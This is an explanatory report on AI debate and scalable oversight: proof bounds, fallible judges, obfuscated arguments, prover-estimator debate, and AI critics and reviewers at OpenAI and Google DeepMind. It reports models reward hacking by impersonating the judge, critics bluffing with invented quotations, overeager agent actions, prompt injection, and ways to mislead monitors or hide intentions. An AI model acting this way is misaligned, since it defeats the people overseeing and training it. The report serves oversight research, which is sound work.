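Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 reads, however complex the problem. That is too low as a general figure, because 20 is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million, and the theorem allows this logarithm to be multiplied by a constant. If the judge's original calculation takes *n*³ gates, the bound is 3 × 20 + 3, or 63 bits, which is still less than the text of a nine-letter word.

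### What the count leaves out

Debate query complexity measures how many bits the judge must read, but not how long the judge needs to understand them. A judge can check a gate quickly, but a step in a real argument may be short and still hard to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, neither of which the judge understands.

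The debate then has to continue until the judge can check an inference by its form alone. If both sides agree that A is the only B and that every B has only one C, the judge can conclude that A has only one C without knowing what the letters stand for. Alice named the *first* mistake at the start, so she can't keep moving to new objections. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this procedure and ask whether people can reliably check statements full of words they don't understand.

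Cross-examination also depends on every error showing up as a faulty step. In the council's lead analysis, every figure is right and the 30% follows from them, so Bob could not dispute the arithmetic. He could instead dispute the unstated assumption that nothing else had changed, and point to the districts that kept their old pipes. The judge would no longer have to think of this comparison, but would still have to decide whether it is fair, which could take an afternoon.

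The debaters' own work doesn't count either. In the pipe example, Bob can find the faulty line by repeating the calculation, which is about as much work as Alice did. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the known methods take exponentially many steps, so the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many, but these debates cover fewer problems. An honest opponent with realistic computing power may also be unable to find a flaw, leaving the judge no step to check.

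For a circuit with a million gates, Alice's transcript contains a million values, and the judge reads three of them. This is practical when machines write the transcript, but the judge depends entirely on Bob to find the right three.

### Judges who make mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If a judge assesses the final step correctly 95% of the time, the verdict can't be more reliable than that. Because the step is small, asking three people takes little effort, and if their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time.

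But judges' average accuracy can be misleading, because a dishonest debater can choose where to put the error. Suppose a judge always gets one kind of step wrong and every other kind right. If that kind makes up 1% of all steps, the judge's average accuracy is 99%, yet Alice could win every time by lying in a step of that kind. When Alice is honest, Bob could win by challenging a correct step of the same kind. Three judges who all make the same mistake would do no better than one. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input as a separate requirement in their safety argument for debate.

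A judge may also fail to carry out an easy check. In another example from Elasky and colleagues, a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0, and the critic said so. The program had no special rule for that case, but the judge wrote in a table of checks that it had one, and confidently dismissed the objection.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper behind these examples, tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker AI judge. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges often summarised the criticism without checking it. In one of these pairings, judges did their own checking in 82% of correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 31% when there was one.

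*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes oversight when both the checks and the person carrying them out are fallible. In its model, a single AI system defends a claim, and a person accepts the claim only if it passes a series of checks. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, *c* the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly, and *a* the lowest chance that an honest AI system supplies what the check needs.

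In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing one check is then 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and its chance of passing *n* checks is at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ. A true claim passes all *n* with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. These bounds hold even if the rounds aren't independent, as long as *q*, *c* and *a* hold in every round, whatever happened earlier. The table shows the results when *q* is 0.5 and *a* is 1.

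| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 0.99) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 0.99) | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 0.9) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 99.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 34.9% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 81.8% | under 0.001% | 12.2% |

A careless person who runs enough checks still rejects nearly all false claims, but also rejects many true ones. Suppose an organisation wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Any number of checks from five to ten guarantees both if the person is 99% reliable, but no number of checks guarantees both if the person is only 90% reliable.

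Several small checks can be safer than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues describe a person checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication would reveal any error, but they assume the person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. The person can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five of these checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time.

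The advantage depends on how hard each check is, which Zhang and colleagues assumed and did not measure. If they halve the assumed difficulty of checking the full multiplication, that check also meets a 5% limit on false acceptances and a 90% minimum for true acceptances.

Their other example shows why an opponent is useful. A conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and it may break only one. A person who checks requirements at random and is 90% reliable needs 332 passed checks to limit false acceptance to 5%. With that many checks, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a sound schedule is practically zero. Going through all 100 requirements once would be better. But if an opponent has found that a speaker is due in two rooms at 10:15, the person only has to compare two entries.

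Zhang and colleagues have not tested their bounds on people, but they ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without the checks that the bounds require. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers unchanged, and 25% of the right ones. Questioning apparently helps little when the questioner can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

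### Disputing a claim chosen at random

Some arguments combine many pieces of evidence, and an opponent may not know which of them are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this situation. Alice splits a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob then either objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, or picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that claim.

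Suppose the judge will accept a statistical method if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the true share is half or less, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones she counted as support. Bob can randomly pick one of the papers she counted and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim, without knowing in advance which papers are bad.

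If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the method, a single false claim would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a reasonable rule for arguments that rest on human judgement, since people will judge some of the pieces wrongly.

The number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, measures fragility. Bob can set the probability of picking each smaller claim so that the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. ρ is about 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers and 50 in the example with 50 out of 99. If the debate goes through *d* levels of smaller claims before the judge checks one, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ.

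With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is 1 in 64, so catching a false claim with 95% probability takes up to 191 debates. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument. In this example, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements. They assume that the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask, and they count Bob's questions as well as the judge's. An AI opponent that could predict the judge's answers might therefore do most of the searching itself and bring only the failed claim to a person.

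The protocol guarantees the right result on each question, while an earlier protocol for the same class of problems guaranteed it only on average. But the guarantee again assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and one rejection were enough for Alice to lose, an honest Alice would get through all 191 debates only about 15% of the time.

An opponent may not be necessary when a conclusion is robust enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs that a single AI system can give to a judge, including for calculations whose results would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements behind them were wrong.

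Mathematical proofs and computer programs usually aren't robust in this sense. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps being right, ρ is 100, and Alice would lose under any stricter limit even if every step were sound. Checking such arguments still requires an opponent who can find the faulty step.

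## Arguments whose flaw the honest critic cannot find

A debate can narrow to one checkable step only if the honest side knows which step is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither can feasibly find the flaw. This is the most extreme case of an error that is harder to refute than to make. A dishonest debater can produce such an argument with little effort, and there may be a quick way to tell that its conclusion is wrong. But refuting it step by step requires finding the flaw, which could take more computation than any AI system has.

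### How the problem arose in human debates

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem in 2020 while testing debate with people as both judges and debaters. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg or a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong, so they couldn't simply work out the answers themselves.

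In Barnes and Christiano's debate experiments, cross-examination and other rules had dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers. But a dishonest debater could still break a wrong answer into many plausible subclaims, and the honest debater couldn't say which was mistaken. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, though they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the problem in theory years earlier, and the experiments showed that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language.

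To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a related statement *A* that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false, because the first fails if *A* is false and the second fails if *A* is true. Nobody can tell which one is false without knowing whether *A* is true, and the debater can make the argument without knowing this.

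The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement. Each round doubles the number of assertions but leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

### A flaw hidden behind a factoring problem

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims the number is prime. Bob can show she is wrong without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A refined version of this test works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but there is no known fast way to factor such numbers.

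Alice therefore makes an argument that Bob can refute only by finding a factor. The smaller factor can't exceed the number's square root, so she splits the candidates up to the square root into two ranges and makes two claims, that the first range contains no factor and that the second contains none either. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. But if he could reliably say which one, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he had factored the number.

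If Bob guesses, the debate reaches a single candidate after about 1,024 splits, and he has about a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of reaching the factor. The judge will almost certainly find that the candidate doesn't divide the number, and Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would succeed in a real debate. Bob could present a proof that his test works and might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics debates were harder because an expert's confidence often comes from experience and intuition, which they may be unable to explain to a layperson.

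### Why sound arguments can look the same

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who rejected all such arguments could reject honest ones too. An expert who knows an answer from experience may need a long chain of simple steps to justify it to a layperson. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement over any single claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

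In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a flaw somewhere. If the opponent must name the flaw to win, obfuscated arguments succeed, but if the opponent only has to say that there must be one, a dishonest opponent can defeat sound arguments.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many flaws. With realistic limits on the debaters' computing power, this shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to roughly those with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

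In their safety argument for debate, Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the primary way that a debate could reach a different result from the one people would reach by judging the entire argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by applying cross-examination to the whole argument. Alice has to write the argument out in steps that people could check, given enough time. For a calculation of *T* steps, the honest side has to do work proportional to *T* log *T*. When human judgements don't vary, the judge has to make only a fixed number of them, however long the argument is.

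Alice can no longer rely on the factoring problem, because she would have to write out a check of about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates. Bob's test takes only a few thousand multiplications to write out.

The drawback is that the full argument has to exist and be short enough to write. A debater defending a piece of software would have to document how and why every part works and answer every plausible objection, whereas in the earlier form of debate the two sides expand only the part they disagree about. Some correct answers may also have no justification short enough to write.

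Human judgement also varies, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict how people would vote. In one example, she excludes a study of caffeine and learning from a review and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters vote, and Alice loses if the result is too far from 75%.

The number of votes needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly small shifts in people's judgements can affect the final answer. With the constants in the paper's proof, a *K* of 1 requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system might accept less certainty, but the votes needed could still be too many to collect.

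### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims and does not have to write out the whole argument. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong:

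1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A fixed rule combines these into a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
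5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim. At the last level, a person judges whether the subclaim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that one range contains a factor but not which one. He gives the claim a probability of 0 and each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, and he states that exactly one range contains a factor. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the first comparison.

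She then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check the range directly, she would be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 each time she was right and losing 0.9 when she was wrong. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. Because Bob gave her claim a probability of 0, she gets no starting reward either.

This works only if Alice knows no more than Bob. If she secretly knew which range contained the factor, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version of the protocol, Irving confirms that the two sides must have similar abilities, for example because they are copies of the same model. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

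### The stability condition

The protocol also has to let Alice win when she is right. Suppose three studies all support her claim, and the rule is to accept the claim if at least two of them do. Bob falsely gives the claim a probability of 10%. To be consistent, he must put the chance that at least two studies fail to support it at 90%. The three studies' chances of failing then add up to at least 180%, so at least one must be 60% or more. Alice picks that study and says Bob's probability that it supports her, which is at most 40%, is too low. When the judge confirms that the study supports her, she gains at least 0.6.

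If Bob instead admits that all three studies support the claim, his new figures imply a probability of 100%, not 10%, and Alice gains 0.9 from the inconsistency. Each round's rewards count more than the previous round's, by a factor of 1.5 in this example, so the 0.9 is worth 0.6 relative to the final round. Bob therefore can't avoid a penalty by telling the truth earlier.

Alice has far less protection when all 100 steps of an argument must be right. Bob can say there is a 90% chance that exactly one step is wrong, without saying which. His figures are consistent, because each step then has a 99.1% chance of being right and the whole claim has a 10% chance. When Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she gains only 0.009.

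The stability condition limits how sensitive an argument's conclusion can be to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being misjudged is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. The value of ρ is 1.5 for the three studies and 100 for the 100-step argument. It equals the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use.

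The main theorem has two parts, where *d* is the number of rounds in which Alice's subclaims are broken down:

- **Completeness:** If Alice answers correctly, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most *s*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where *s* is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η smaller by using more computation.

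With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice receives at least 1/256 on average. If she answers only half the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 1/512 + η. Training can therefore reward honesty only if η is smaller than 1/512, the difference between 1/256 and 1/512.

The protocol's soundness doesn't depend on arguments being stable, so it does not reward a false argument merely because it is delicate. But a correct argument can also be delicate, and the protocol rejects it too if Alice has no stable alternative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this form. Like rejecting unchecked work by default, this safeguard also discards sound work. They suggest that future protocols might handle mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and use probabilities for subclaims that depend on human judgement.

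Barnes, commenting on the 2025 post, praised the mathematics but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original challenge was to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one, and this protocol doesn't do that. Barnes added that honest debaters might make their arguments more stable by using several independent lines of evidence, and that the debaters in 2020 might have done too little of this. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

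Bob's workload is another limitation. In the soundness theorem, the bound on the size of his strategy contains the factor 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The theorem therefore supports the claim that Bob needs only comparable effort, but only when each claim has very few subclaims. The theorem also proves only that a suitable strategy exists. The proof uses the true answers to construct it, so in practice training would have to find one some other way.

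Li and colleagues' later protocol gives Bob a simpler task. In the example with ten ranges, he could win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. His instructions also stay the same whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on hers. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

### The corrected theorem

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint (June 2025). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors. The problem was the original definition of stability, which limited changes in conditional probabilities, which depend on whether other subclaims are true. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

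The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose each of three studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of being faulty, they are all wrong 10% of the time. Learning that one study is wrong then raises the chance that the next is wrong from 10% to 100%. This case would violate a 10% limit on each study's chance of error given errors in the others, but the corrected definition allows it because it limits only each study's overall chance of error. Under that definition, a majority of the three can be wrong up to 15% of the time, which is 1.5 times the limit for a single study.

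The first version also proposed gathering independent evidence to make an argument stable, but a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* works out this difficulty in detail. If the errors in any two studies have a correlation of just 0.01, averaging any number of studies is no more precise than averaging 100 independent ones. According to the post, no specialist had checked the work, but this result follows from the standard formula for the variance of an average.

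### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) present what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge and checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to find the estimator's mistakes.

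Neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

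Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and argue that model size is not the only cause. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because models that fail to produce relevant subclaims can't play the game properly under any incentives. It also didn't test whether the game protects against obfuscation. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure how often obfuscated arguments appeared.

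Researchers still lack a good estimate of how often current models produce such arguments. Many debate experiments have used reading tasks in which only the debaters see the passage. A debater can often refute a false claim about the passage by quoting a short part of it, so these experiments are unlikely to reveal flaws that are hard to locate. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem.

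*FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers datasets in which the errors in flawed solutions are marked. Researchers can use them to check whether a debater found the real flaw or won with a misleading objection. To measure obfuscation, they would also need cases where a debater knows a solution is wrong but can't locate the error.

Finding out how often honest debaters have stable arguments requires a different test. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau suggests having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when they can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to find other evidence about which proof the textbook is likely to use.

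## AI critics and automated reviewers

A critic is an AI model whose task is to point out flaws in another model's work. A person who works with a critic judges whether the flaws it reports are real instead of searching for flaws themselves.

### Human time per error found

Some of an AI critic's alarms are false, and a person has to spend time judging those too. The critic's precision, *p*, is the share of its alarms that are real errors. If a person needs *t* minutes to judge each alarm, they spend an average of *t*/*p* minutes for each real error they find. At five minutes per alarm, that is 6.25 minutes if *p* is 0.8 and 50 minutes if *p* is 0.1.

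Even 50 minutes is much less than an unaided search takes when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a 30-minute check catches 70% of errors, reviewers spend 30 / (0.02 × 0.7) minutes, or almost 36 hours, for each error they find.

False alarms can take longer to judge than real ones, as with the false reports sent to cURL, and the formula then underestimates the time needed. If a real alarm takes 5 minutes to judge and a false one takes 15, a person checking a critic with a precision of 0.1 spends 5 + 9 × 15 = 140 minutes per real error found.

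An AI critic's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as the work under review improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of sound ones, and a person takes five minutes to check each flag. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the critic's precision is 80%, and the person needs an average of 6.25 minutes to find each real error. If only 2% are wrong, precision is about 25%, and finding each real error takes about 20 minutes.

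### Why deployed critics stay quiet

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision over recall. Its formula for the value of a comment is *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the effort of verifying it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making if *p* is above (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). If *S* is 60 minutes, *V* is five and *F* is ten, the threshold is 21%. A comment about a typo may not be worth making even when it is certainly correct, because it saves less time than it takes to verify.

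*F* is hard to estimate because it includes lost trust. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, so it protects nothing even if it could have found many errors.

An AI critic tuned for precision misses more errors. Suppose some code contains 100 errors, and each alarm takes five minutes to check. On a strict setting, the critic raises 50 alarms, of which 40 are real. On a loose setting, it raises 800, of which 80 are real. The loose setting takes an average of 50 minutes of checking per error found, but the 40 additional errors require checking 750 additional alarms, or about 94 minutes per error. The loose setting is worthwhile if a missed error would take more than 94 minutes to deal with later and somebody reads all 800 alarms.

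False alarms matter less when the critic's verdict is used only as a training signal, because no one has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker for training, but advise against using the same checker for both training and human users.

### Early critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) started from the idea that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. They trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, alone or with up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

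People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, though most of the additional flaws were minor. They might have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also asked writers to plant a hard-to-detect flaw. People found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers considered 71% of the flaws listed with critiques valid, and 73% of those listed without. The critiques therefore raised recall with little loss of precision, but people who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

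McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that contractors rated highly. Other contractors, reviewing the code unaided, caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

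CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or non-existent problems than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but raised more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, so the difference reflects which answers it flagged as well as how much its critiques helped people see the flaws. If each critique took five minutes to judge, finding a serious problem that the first rater had missed would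 take about 21 minutes.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI had a code reviewer in everyday use as part of Codex, its coding agent. It reviewed every pull request in the company's internal repositories and more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, and that authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments.

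If roughly 52.7% of the reviewer's comments are useful and each comment takes five minutes to judge, finding a useful one takes about 9.5 minutes. The true share may differ, since authors may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change because it is quicker than arguing.

Five minutes may also be too low an estimate. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) describes several comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to evaluate the reviewer, and they also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. A critic therefore saves the most time when its alarms go to someone who already knows the work.

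Many earlier automated reviewers received little more than the changed lines of code. A reviewer that sees only those lines can't tell whether a change to one function breaks another file that uses it. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Better information can improve both precision and recall, whereas stricter instructions raise precision but lower recall.

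The reviewer also found a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens (word fragments) used by the model that wrote the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. But the known issues had all been raised by an earlier AI reviewer and confirmed by people, so the test left out any errors that the earlier reviewer had missed. The test shows that many errors take less computation to find than the code took to write, but not that most do.

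An AI reviewer can also make people less careful. Trębacz says developers have already begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code and may take its approval to mean the code is safe. Suppose a person catches 70% of errors and the AI reviewer catches 60%. If they miss errors independently and the person still checks everything, together they catch 88%. If the person checks only what the AI flags, the two catch at most 60%, less than the 70% the person would catch alone.

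Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests have later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the AI reviewer has helped so far. They give no figures for this, and the evidence comes from the company that sells the tool. Elsewhere, AI review has not clearly shortened human reviewers' queues.

### Approving an agent's actions

OpenAI has also given an AI reviewer some decisions that people used to make. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit project files but can't, for example, use the internet. It used to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox, unless the user had turned the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second Codex agent approves or denies these requests, based on what the user wanted and how much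 harm the action could do.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Codex now stops for human approval about 200 times less often.

Human approval had often been a weak safeguard. Some users approved commands they didn't understand, while others switched to a mode without restrictions or wrote a rule that allowed every command starting with "python". The formula *t*/*p* helps explain why. If the seven denied actions were the only ones worth stopping, just under 1% of the requests deserved a refusal. Even at 30 seconds per request, a person would have spent about 51 minutes reviewing requests for each action they stopped.

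In tests on invented cases, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as sending data somewhere the user had not intended. Across three categories of attack, it also denied 99.3% of actions caused by hostile instructions hidden in text that Codex had read. If all seven denials per 10,000 actions were correct, and real harmful actions resembled the invented overeager ones, the agent would miss about 75 harmful actions in every million actions.

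OpenAI did not report how many of the same cases human users would have stopped, so it is unclear whether the reviewing agent is more accurate than a tired person. Testers found ways to mislead the agent. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the agent reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and such a request can look harmless.

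### Training with a critic

A critic can also help an AI judge whose verdicts serve as training rewards. Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of such verdicts, without training a model on them. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's score for identifying right and wrong answers rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for the mistake.

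In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, scoring 76 to 91% when checking but solving only 60 to 74% of the tasks. But the critic made no clear difference in the two pairings where the judge was about as good at checking as the critic. This suggests that a critic has to check better than the judge to help, though five pairings are too few to be sure. Where the critic helped, its first objection provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

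Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models with a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI judge assigns the rewards. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking.

The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge that did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and attacked the solution before the judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

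In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. This did not happen with a real critic, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% in the run that rewarded right answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two runs. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That is useful for tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

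These results depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the critic often bluffed when the judge was weaker, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply largely made up for the weaker judge, but further rounds made no difference. The researchers did not use these debates to train the models, so the critics had no chance to learn from them how to bluff.

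The reward encourages this behaviour, because the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In some runs, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. If a critic objects to every solution and 75% of them are right, only a quarter of its objections concern wrong answers. At five minutes per objection, a person would spend an average of 20 minutes to find each wrong answer. A critic trained this way may work for an AI judge that reads everything, but a busy programmer would soon ignore it.

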